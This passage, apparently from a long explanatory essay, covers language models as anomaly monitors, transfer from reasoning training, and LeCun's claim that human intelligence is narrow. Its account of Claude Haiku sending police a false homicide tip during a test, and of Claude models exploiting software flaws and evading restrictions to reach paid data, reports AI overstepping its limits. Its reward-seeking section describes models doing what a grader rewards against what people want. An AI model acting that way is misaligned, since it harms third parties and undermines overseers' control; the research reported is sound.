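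### Language models as monitors

Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect unusual scenes that other software misses. Twice a second, an object detector turned the view from a simulated car into a list of phrases, such as "a traffic light on a truck". A language model then reasoned through the list and assessed whether anything in it might cause the car to make a mistake. The 50 unusual scenes included stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and objects such as an elephant or an airplane in the next lane. The researchers also ran two older kinds of monitor on the same drives. One checked for signs that the object detector was unreliable, and the other checked for images that looked unlike normal driving.

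| Monitor | Odd scenes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with error-free scene descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Detector of unreliable perception | 30% | 7% |
| Detector of unusual-looking images | 48% | 21% |

A scene counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while the odd object was in view, so even random alarms would have caught some. Random alarms can't explain the whole result, because the detector of unusual-looking images had almost the same false alarm rate but caught about half as many scenes. The language model was text-davinci-003, which is far weaker than current models. Most of its mistakes came from the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that weren't there.

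The language model was poor at catching ordinary errors of perception. It flagged 9% of the cases in which the object detector mislabelled or misplaced something, while the monitor designed for this flagged 80%, at similar rates of false alarm. This makes sense, because the language model received only the description and could not detect a pedestrian missing from it. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

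The researchers also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. They added either an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, or one that didn't. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the harmless objects, while a conventional detector flagged 51% and 24%. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object, often for no clear reason. Knowing what would confuse a person helped only modestly to predict when the arm would fail.

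A monitor for a moving vehicle also has to be fast. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a quick detector that compares each new scene with records of ordinary drives. In early trials on the same truck and billboard scenes, comparing written descriptions this way did not beat step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Slow reasoning seems to add something that a quick comparison misses.

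Elhafsi and colleagues designed these scenes, which were new to the car, and put examples of typical pitfalls into the prompts. Their results are good evidence that a language model can recognise an odd scene when told to look for one, but weaker evidence that it would do so without being asked.

### Using language models to find classifiers' blind spots

A language model can also help before anything goes wrong, by suggesting cases that a classifier's engineers didn't think of. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) used GPT-3.5 to improve smaller text classifiers on three tasks, including deciding whether a film review was favourable. They collected cases where a classifier was confidently wrong, many of which they had produced by changing a word or a few letters. In one review, changing "haphazard"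 to "thoughtless" caused an error.

GPT-3.5 first described what might have caused each of a classifier's errors. It then suggested a different weakness the classifier might have, and wrote new training examples for both. After retraining on these examples, the classifiers made 22% fewer confident errors, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same. When people did the same work, the reduction was 16% and the cost was more than ten times as high. However, people did better than GPT-3.5 on some tasks that were more familiar to them.

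That is useful, but more than three-quarters of the confident errors remained. The method also starts from known errors, so it is best at finding weaknesses close to them.

### General models at the wheel

Engineers can have a general model drive the car instead of using a language model as a monitor. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and produces a path for the car. Its developers built it because systems that learn by imitating human drivers remain unreliable in rare and dangerous situations, where they have few examples to imitate. They started from a general vision-language model and trained it on explanations of what in a scene caused the driver's decision.

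Reinforcement learning then improved the quality of the written reasoning by 45% and its consistency with the car's actions by 37%. Another AI model graded the quality, so the 45% doesn't measure whether the car drove more safely. Consistency matters because an explanation is of little use if the car does something else.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities while its driverless taxis kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. CBS News's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the company had recalled thousands of cars in June after some drove past ramp-closure signs into those zones. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when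 police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

A recall shows what the cars did wrong but not what type of model was responsible, so these cases aren't direct evidence against general-purpose models. Both involved closed parts of freeways, which suggests that fixing one failure may not prevent a very similar one. A human driver usually understands what an arrangement of cones is for, even if they have never seen that arrangement before.

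Stopping is the obvious fallback when a system can't cope, but it can do harm. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of flooded streets. The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, yet one car still blocked traffic at a flooded intersection, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

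### How general models fail

General-purpose models sometimes invent things and state them with confidence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged in 2023 that the models of the time made up scholarly citations and court cases. A model trained to predict the next word assigns probabilities that add up to 100%, so it always has something to write. If it has learned what references to court cases look like, it can produce a realistic one without having learned of any relevant case. The risk is presumably greatest where there is little relevant training text, as is the case for many unexpected situations.

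General models' answers can also depend on wording that shouldn't matter. Casares, Loe and colleagues objected in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022) that reports of impressive results from language models usually relied on selected tasks, the best prompts and a lenient reading of the output. In their own experiment with ordinary users, GPT-3 had only a limited understanding of what people were asking for. Developers have since trained models extensively to follow everyday instructions, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

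The underlying difficulty remains, because any system that works through words depends on how someone describes the situation. The monitor for the robot arm missed a light brown hat that looked very much like an orange bowl, because it treated "light brown" and "orange" as different colours. CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points when researchers replaced ImageNet's names for the objects with the names ObjectNet's creators had given them.

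The most serious failures happen when a model can act. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things its Claude models had done on real websites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned in a July test to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending information to the police, which the model used to submit a false tip.

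The model was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

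Nobody had prepared the model for this page, yet it worked out what the form was for and filled it in plausibly. But it lacked the judgement to see that a test is no reason to send false information to the police. Most people with the same instructions would have realised this at once, although no rule mentioned it. A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a list of labels, because somebody has to think of every item beforehand.

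One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and this one involved Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models. But the report also described Claude models exploiting software flaws and working around restrictions to reach paid data. Restrictions were already in place in those cases, so clearer instructions would probably not have been enough.

### Which surprises general models can handle

General models may succeed where classifiers fail, but a situation that nobody planned for isn't necessarily new to the model. Tesla's software mishandled the truck full of traffic lights, yet people have written a great deal about trucks, cargo and traffic lights. General models do best in situations like this, which the developers didn't foresee but whose parts are all covered in human writing. Since most odd events in daily life are new combinations of familiar things, this is a large advantage,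 and it supports the reply to Dreyfus.

The advantage shrinks when something is missing from the training data as well as from the developers' plans. CLIP's results on drawings illustrate this risk, but CLIP could not reason, and a current model might work out an answer that CLIP could only have recognised. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 deliberately create this situation with unfamiliar games. Reasoning helps much less when the model's input is wrong, as it was when the object detector misreported the scene.

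Actions need a stricter standard than descriptions. If a model's job is only to describe a strange web page, it has handled the surprise once it describes the page correctly. If its job is to act, it must also recognise when it should do nothing or ask someone. The false tip shows that a model can understand a page well and still get this wrong.

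## Whether training on narrow reasoning tasks improves performance elsewhere

General models can often reason about a street scene or a web page without specific preparation. Developers teach much of that reasoning with mathematics and coding problems whose answers can be checked, so its usefulness for other tasks depends on how well it transfers.

Researchers measure transfer by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Training on one checkable task often improves performance on other checkable tasks, sometimes by tens of percentage points, although part of the biggest gains comes from the model learning how to format its answer. Gains in law, finance and medicine are small or absent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The largest models train on so many kinds of task that it is hard to tell transfer from direct practice.

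### How reasoning training works

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder on dividing 7¹⁰⁰ by 5, which is 1. Reasoning training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with the known one. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code on test cases instead.
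3. The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the words of the better attempts become more probable and the words of the worse ones less probable.

The third step differs between algorithms. In the version that Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, and most of the other researchers in this area used,

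advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are right, each right attempt has an advantage of only 0.38, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The algorithm also limits the size of each update. With a common setting, making a good attempt more than 20% more probable than before does not improve the training objective any further.

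The grading program checks only the final answer, so a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached through flawless reasoning. Over thousands of problems, though, sound reasoning produces correct answers more often than guessing.

### What could carry over

During this process, the model learns only from rewards for text it writes itself, without textbooks or worked solutions. Training can therefore make useful habits more frequent, such as checking a calculation, splitting a problem into parts, or switching approaches when one isn't working. These habits are useful in tax law as well as in algebra, so they could carry over.

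Training on narrow reasoning tasks can't supply facts from other fields. A model that hasn't learned the safe dose of a drug won't discover it by practising algebra, however carefully it checks its work. Whether such training improves judgement is harder to say. An equation comes with all the information needed to solve it, so solving equations gives little practice in deciding whether the information is good enough. It could even teach a model the bad habit of always answering, because a wrong answer is usually penalised no more than a blank one.

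Some direct evidence suggests that training changes method more than content. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined which words a model favoured more after training on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, these were largely connecting words such as "But" and "So", whereas after the model learned to imitate another model's solutions, they included many words unrelated to the task.

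### From one checkable task to another

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, built more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on one category of problem at a time and tested it on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
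| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC (grid puzzles) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Stojanovski and colleagues give the two largest gains as 29.1% and 22.3%, but these are percentage points. Accuracy in algebra more than doubled, and accuracy in geometry rose from almost zero.

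These are large gains for problems the model had never practised. They are larger than the gains on similar problems, where one would normally expect practice to help most. When the researchers trained the model on some algebra tasks and tested it on another, accuracy rose by only 11.7 points. The comparison is rough because the tests differed in difficulty.

Results also depended on the model. Training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry raised Qwen's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. Similar training raised a similarly sized Llama model's score from 45.1% to 46.2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

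Li and colleagues found that training on one reasoning task can worsen performance on others. They used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruct model, which has also learned to follow instructions. They trained each on 10,000 general mathematics problems or on 10,000 rounds of Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

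| Starting model | Trained on | Coding | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing further | 67% | 9% |
| Base | General mathematics | 61% | 24% |
| Base | Countdown | 30% | 21% |
| Instruct | Nothing further | 73% | 21% |
| Instruct | General mathematics | 66% | 27% |
| Instruct | Countdown | 71% | 27% |

Every time, training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles and lowered the average coding score. Training on puzzles also helped with mathematics. After the base model practised puzzles about who is lying, its score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, rose from 56% to 68%.

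The harm to coding is less clear from the individual tests than from the averages. After general mathematics training, the base model scored higher on one of the two coding tests (82%, up from 70%) and much lower on the other (39%, down from 65%). A general loss of programming ability would presumably have lowered both scores.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of over 360 games drawn in text characters. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, then tested each copy on the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym. The copy trained on games got 63.5% right, compared with 62.3% for the mathematics copy, 59.0% for the coding copy and 56.0% for the model with no further training. The games copy's lead over the mathematics copy was probably not due to chance, since the 95% interval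 for the difference ran from 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

This is some of the better evidence for transfer, because playing a game move by move is quite unlike answering a written question. But Reasoning Gym has its own games category, and every problem in it has a checkable answer. Changes in performance on competition mathematics and real software repairs, which are further from the training, were inconclusive.

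### How much of the gain is answer format

A program that checks a model's answers has to find them first, for example by looking for a number in a box at the end or for text between two markers. If the model reasons correctly but puts its answer somewhere else, the program usually marks it wrong. Reasoning training rewards the expected layout along with the right answer, so a model's score can jump even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

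In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements by finding counterexamples, such as the number 2 for the claim that every prime is odd. They first trained the model to imitate correct counterexamples, then used reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%, although the training included none of those problems.

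That result overstates the transfer. The starting score was low largely because the model didn't put its answers where the program looked for them. The imitation stage taught it to do so, and the score had reached 55% by the end of that stage. GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, gives a better estimate of the gain in reasoning because the model laid out its answers correctly there from the start. Its score was 83% at the start, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning. The overall gain of 5 points is still real transfer, but it is about a tenth of the headline figure.

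The same problem probably affects other results. Li and colleagues' base model scored 0.3% on one set of logic puzzles, then 21% after mathematics training and 31% after coding training. Coding practice seems unlikely to have taught the model that much about logic puzzles, and the instruct version had scored 32% with no extra training. Format can also make a model appear to get worse. The researchers read the base model's output after coding training and found that inconsistent layout prevented the program from finding its answers on other tasks.

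Some gains do reflect better reasoning. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, counted format errors separately when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base. Before training, only 1.8% of its answers on MATH-500 had sound reasoning in the wrong format, while 26.6% had faulty reasoning. Training on mathematics cut the share with faulty reasoning to 19.6%. The model's starting score was 71.6%, whereas Zouak and colleagues' closely related model started at 13% on the same test, which shows how much the testing arrangements matter. A transfer result is weak evidence about reasoning unless the study separates format errors from faulty reasoning, especially if the starting score is close to zero.

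### How training can carry over a bad habit

Zouak and colleagues also found unwanted transfer. After training to imitate counterexamples, the model identified none of 347 true theorems in the style of the training questions as true, down from 27% before. All the statements in its training examples had been false, and it had apparently learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample to any statement.

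Reinforcement learning corrected this, but how much it helped depended on the reward. One version gave partial credit for a failed counterexample that met some of the conditions, so trying always scored higher than declining. The other rewarded only examples that contradicted the statement's conclusion, and gave any other example the same score as declining. Both versions made the model about equally good at disproving false statements, but the model trained with partial credit recognised 33% of the true theorems, compared with 66% for the other.

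A score on the training task would not have shown this difference in how well the models judge when to decline. One model had learned from the reward that declining is sometimes reasonable, even though the training data contained no true theorems.

### Law, medicine and conversation

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains extend to fields where reasoning depends on knowledge and context. They gave 16 tests to 18 open models that had been through reinforcement learning and to each model's earlier version. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Six of the 18 improved outside their own fields, and of two sizes of the same coding model, one lost 23 points and the other gained 24.

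Their controlled experiment is easier to interpret. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Mathematics training improved performance in mathematics and code but lowered accuracy on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. Code training also lowered accuracy on that group. The copy trained on other subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it had practised.

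Hu and colleagues conclude that gains from training carry over only to fields where the reasoning has a similar structure. That seems broadly right for mathematics and code, but their evidence about other fields is weaker. One finance model in their collection scored 1.3% on a set of medical research questions, down from 3.3% before its training. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe", so guessing would score far higher. Both scores must therefore mostly reflect something other than medical reasoning. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model, accuracy in other fields rose by 1.4 points.

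Huan and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained two copies on mathematics problems only, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions from a stronger model.

| Average score on tests of | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28% | 50% | 54% |
| Other reasoning | 30% | 45% | 51% |
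| Tasks needing little reasoning | 46% | 21% | 53% |

The two copies did almost equally well at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost more than half its score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept these abilities and improved slightly. This is likely because reinforcement learning only strengthens attempts the model already produces, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues found that the imitating copy's word choices had drifted further from the original's.

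To summarise transfer in one number, they use an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

Any index value above zero means some of the gain carried over. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored about 80 on other reasoning tests. But relative gains are very large when the starting score is low, and on one planning test the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Every trained copy reached at least 65% on that test, including one that had made little progress in mathematics, so much of the rise may again be due to format. Without the planning test, the index would be about 15. The smallest gain was on HeadQA, a set of medical questions, where the score rose from 37.6% to 40.2%.

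The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found useful transfer to code and little to medicine. They also started with different kinds of model. Huan and colleagues used a base model that had never learned to answer questions properly, so almost any sensible training would have helped it. Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a much stronger one. Their setup is closer to that of a developer adding more mathematics training to a finished model, and they found smaller benefits outside mathematics.

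Yin and colleagues tested transfer in both directions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts and varied the prompts and the reward separately. For open-ended conversation, where no program can check the answer, they used a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people would like a response.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH-500 | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
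|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and coding about as much as training on mathematics did, even though nobody told the model whether its answers were right. Training on mathematics improved conversation only about half as much as training on conversation did. On the hardest competition problems, the model trained on mathematics with an answer checker scored slightly higher, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

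This result counts against the view that mathematics is especially good training for reasoning. If training on ordinary conversation works just as well, the gain may come from something common to both, such as practice in writing out an orderly answer and following it through. Perhaps the base model could already solve many of these problems and needed only a little training of any kind to do so reliably. Most of the gain in mathematics and coding was present after only 1,000 prompts, which fits that explanation.

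In the conversation test, another language model judged which of two responses was better, so the test measures only how appealing an answer is to a judge. An answer the judge preferred might still be bad advice for someone deciding whether to take a job, and none of these experiments followed a decision to its outcome.

### Small experiments and the largest models

The controlled experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most needed little computing power. Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours on eight processors, and Zouak and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card. Large developers work at a much larger scale. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes reinforcement learning across about a million environments, meaning tasks that a program can run and score. The biggest runs use more than 10,000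 processors for weeks.

Model size alone may not improve transfer. Among the open models that Hu and colleagues compared, larger versions gained more in the fields they had trained on than elsewhere. The gap also widened as training on mathematics continued. But these models had at most 32 billion parameters and trained on one or two fields, whereas the largest developers now train on many.

The best evidence of what the largest models can do in one field comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It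 therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Training on problems with known answers can evidently lead to results well beyond them, at least within mathematics. A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, and answer format cannot explain a correct proof. The use of single prompts also left little room for a mathematician to steer the model towards the answer.

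The release is much weaker evidence about other fields. Mathematics suits reasoning training better than almost any other subject. The manuscripts contain no evidence about whether the model would be equally impressive at planning a hospital's budget. Even if it were, we could not conclude that its skill came from training on mathematics, because developers train on so many environments that it might have practised budgeting directly. The same difficulty arose with CLIP, whose success on drawings turned out to depend on the millions of drawings in its training data.

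The distinction between transfer and direct practice matters most for problems that nobody can turn into a training environment. Developers can build huge numbers of scored tasks, but many of the wider problems people face have no score. On those problems, a model has to rely on whatever skills transfer from the tasks it trained on.

### What more varied training might favour

If practice on one kind of task transfers unevenly, one possible remedy is to train on more kinds. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

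As a simplified example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training. If all the rounds use a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn rewards in every round, just as a general method can. If the developer splits the rounds evenly across 100 environments, each local trick can earn rewards in only 100 rounds, while the general method can still earn them in all 10,000.

Checking one's work is a general method of this kind, so the prediction gives some reason to expect transfer. But working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, which researchers call reward-seeking, is also a general method. *Physics of RL*, an essay about an earlier toy model, reports that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. A reward-seeking model could do well on many new tests and still give poor advice on decisions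 that nobody grades.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reasoning training, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been less varied than o3's, which would fit the framework, but neither experiment isolated the effect of training variety.

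## Whether human intelligence is itself narrow

The uneven transfer from reasoning training is a weakness specific to language models only if people generalise better. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that human intelligence is highly specialised too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replies that brains are "extremely general".

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring human intelligence against different sets of problems. Human intelligence is extremely narrow when measured against all mathematically possible problems, but so is the intelligence of any machine anyone could build. On the problems people actually face, each person's skills are fairly narrow, but their ability to learn new skills is broad.

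### LeCun's argument

On The Information Bottleneck podcast in December 2025 (*EP20*), LeCun objected that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, which he said only seems general, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, Goldfeder and two colleagues developed the argument in their February 2026 paper, which also criticises definitions of AGI.

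Crossing a cluttered room is easy for people and hard for robots, while chess is hard for people and easy for computers. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues begin by explaining it through evolution. They say people find a task easy, however complicated it is, if their ancestors' survival depended on it. They accept that people adapt extremely well to such tasks, but claim that people can't reach a high level at many others.

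Chess is their main example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, yet programs that aren't particularly hard to write play much better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun explained on the podcast that people lack the memory and speed to search the huge tree of moves and replies that strong play requires.

Losing to a computer shows that people play chess at a low level, but it doesn't show that their intelligence is narrow. Almost anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a sensible game against another beginner, whereas Deep Blue could not have learned a card game. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. But some blind people have learned to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, so people can reach a modest level in this too.

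The last part of the argument is that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. LeCun illustrated this with the example of a gas in an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. We can measure a gas's pressure and temperature, but a full description would include the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists treat the missing information as entropy. LeCun thinks the molecules' movements may have strong structure that people cannot perceive.

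He may be right, but the claim is very hard to test, because any example of a blind spot would be one that somebody had noticed. People have also discovered many of their limits, such as being unable to see ultraviolet light or hold a hundred digits in mind, and they use instruments and notebooks to compensate.

### Counting the functions a brain can represent

LeCun also uses a counting argument to try to show how narrow human intelligence is. In the interview he called it a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and he supposed that each fibre is either on or off. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as deciding whether a cow is in view, is then a function that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of signals.

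With two fibres there are 2 × 2 = 4 patterns. Each pattern can have either answer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. In general, n fibres give 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) functions:

| On-off inputs | Possible patterns | Yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | About 10^301,030 | About 2^(10^301,030) |

In the interview, LeCun gave the number of functions as two to the one million, which is the number of patterns. He gave the correct figure when he repeated the argument in his exchange with Hassabis.

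For the brain, LeCun assumed 10^14 connections between nerve cells and 32 bits to describe each one, or 3.2 × 10^15 bits in total. A system with B bits of storage has at most 2^B different states, and each state gives at most one function. The brain can therefore represent no more than 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions, however much it learns. As a share of all the functions, this is

2^(3.2 × 10^15) / 2^(10^301,030) = 2^(3.2 × 10^15 − 10^301,030)

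which is zero for every practical purpose.

The assumptions are crude, but better ones would not change the result. Real nerve fibres carry more than on-off signals, which would make the number of possible functions even larger. If the brain stored a billion times as much as LeCun assumed, its exponent would rise to 3.2 × 10^24, which is still far smaller than 10^301,030.

The trouble is that the same calculation makes every other system narrow too:

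| System | Storage in bits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, at 16 bits per parameter | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| Human brain, on LeCun's estimate | 3.2 × 10^15 |
| A computer with one bit for every atom in the observable universe | About 10^80 |
| A system that could represent any of the functions | About 10^301,030 |

GPT-3 is narrower than a person on this measure, and a language model would need about 200 trillion parameters to match human breadth. But the differences among the first three rows are tiny compared with the gap between them and the last row. The count therefore can't show that people are narrow in any sense in which an AI system might be broad.

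No one would want most of these functions anyway. Almost all of them follow no rule, so the only way to specify one is to list its answer for each of the 10^301,030 patterns. Suppose we count only the problems someone could describe in a million characters, about the length of a long novel. At 8 bits per character, there are at most 2^(8,000,000) such descriptions, far fewer than LeCun's limit for the brain. People may still be unable to solve some of these problems, but the brain's storage limit gives no reason to think so.

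In a more convincing thought experiment from the interview, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain still gets all the information, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where nerve cells connect mostly to their neighbours. LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people.

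Nobody has run this experiment, but LeCun is probably right. Unlike a random function, scrambled vision still has patterns to learn. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit would learn it as easily as ordinary vision. Such a network would usually do worse at ordinary vision than one designed around neighbouring pixels. So the brain seems to be specialised even among problems that have patterns to learn.

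### What the no free lunch theorem proves

A similar point applies to learning. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the first versions of the no free lunch theorem in the 1990s. According to its best-known form, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal, and a smaller version of their example is enough to prove a simple case. Suppose that bowls differ only in being hot or cold and bright or dull. That makes four kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible worlds. A learner tastes three kinds and has to predict the fourth:

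| Bowl | Has the learner tasted it? | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and bright | Yes | Tasty | Tasty |
| Hot and dull | Yes | Tasty | Tasty |
| Cold and bright | Yes | Not tasty | Not tasty |
| Cold and dull | No | Not tasty | Tasty |

Only these two of the sixteen worlds fit what the learner has tasted. A sensible learner concludes that hot bowls are tasty and cold ones aren't, which is right in world A and wrong in world B. A perverse learner that always predicts against the obvious pattern is right in B instead. The three tasted bowls could have had eight different sets of labels, and each set leaves two worlds that differ only in the fourth bowl. Any learner is right in one world of each pair, and so in exactly eight of the sixteen. If all sixteen are equally likely, the sensible learner predicts the fourth bowl no better than a coin toss would.

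The same pairing works for any number of cases. For any case the learner hasn't seen, each possible world can be matched with the one that differs only in that case. The training examples are identical in both worlds, so the learner makes the same prediction in both and is right in one of them. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe the partner as an "inverse" problem, on which a good classifier does badly. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorem leaves out the training cases because a learner's ability to reproduce them could give misleading results. In the oatmeal example, a learner could get three bowls out of four right from memory alone.

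The proof depends on giving all the worlds equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the fourth bowl is then equally likely to be tasty or not, whatever the other three were like. Naturally, all methods are equally good when nothing can be learned. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that Wolpert never justified the equal weights, and that his critics were wrong to accept the burden of proving that the real world is different.

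A weaker version of the theorem needs no weights. For any method that learns only from data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does well. Each such method therefore relies on assumptions about what problems are like, which researchers call its inductive bias. The sensible learner, for example, assumed that one feature was probably enough to explain the taste.

The weaker version supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that no system could be the best at every computable task. It doesn't support their claim that a specialist will usually beat a generalist in practice, because that depends on how much the tasks have in common. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take a set of assumptions as input alongside the data. Engineers can then use one method in many fields by changing the assumptions for each.

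### Real problems have patterns

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply more directly to the theorem in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, arguing that real problems are very unlike random ones. They measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of two million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce them.

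Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses. For a random string x of n on-off digits, with complexity K(x),

probability that K(x) ≤ n − k is at most 2^(1−k)

so at most one string in 512 can be shortened by 10 digits, and at most one in about a million by 21. Averaging over all possible problems, as the no free lunch theorem does, therefore means averaging almost entirely over problems without a pattern.

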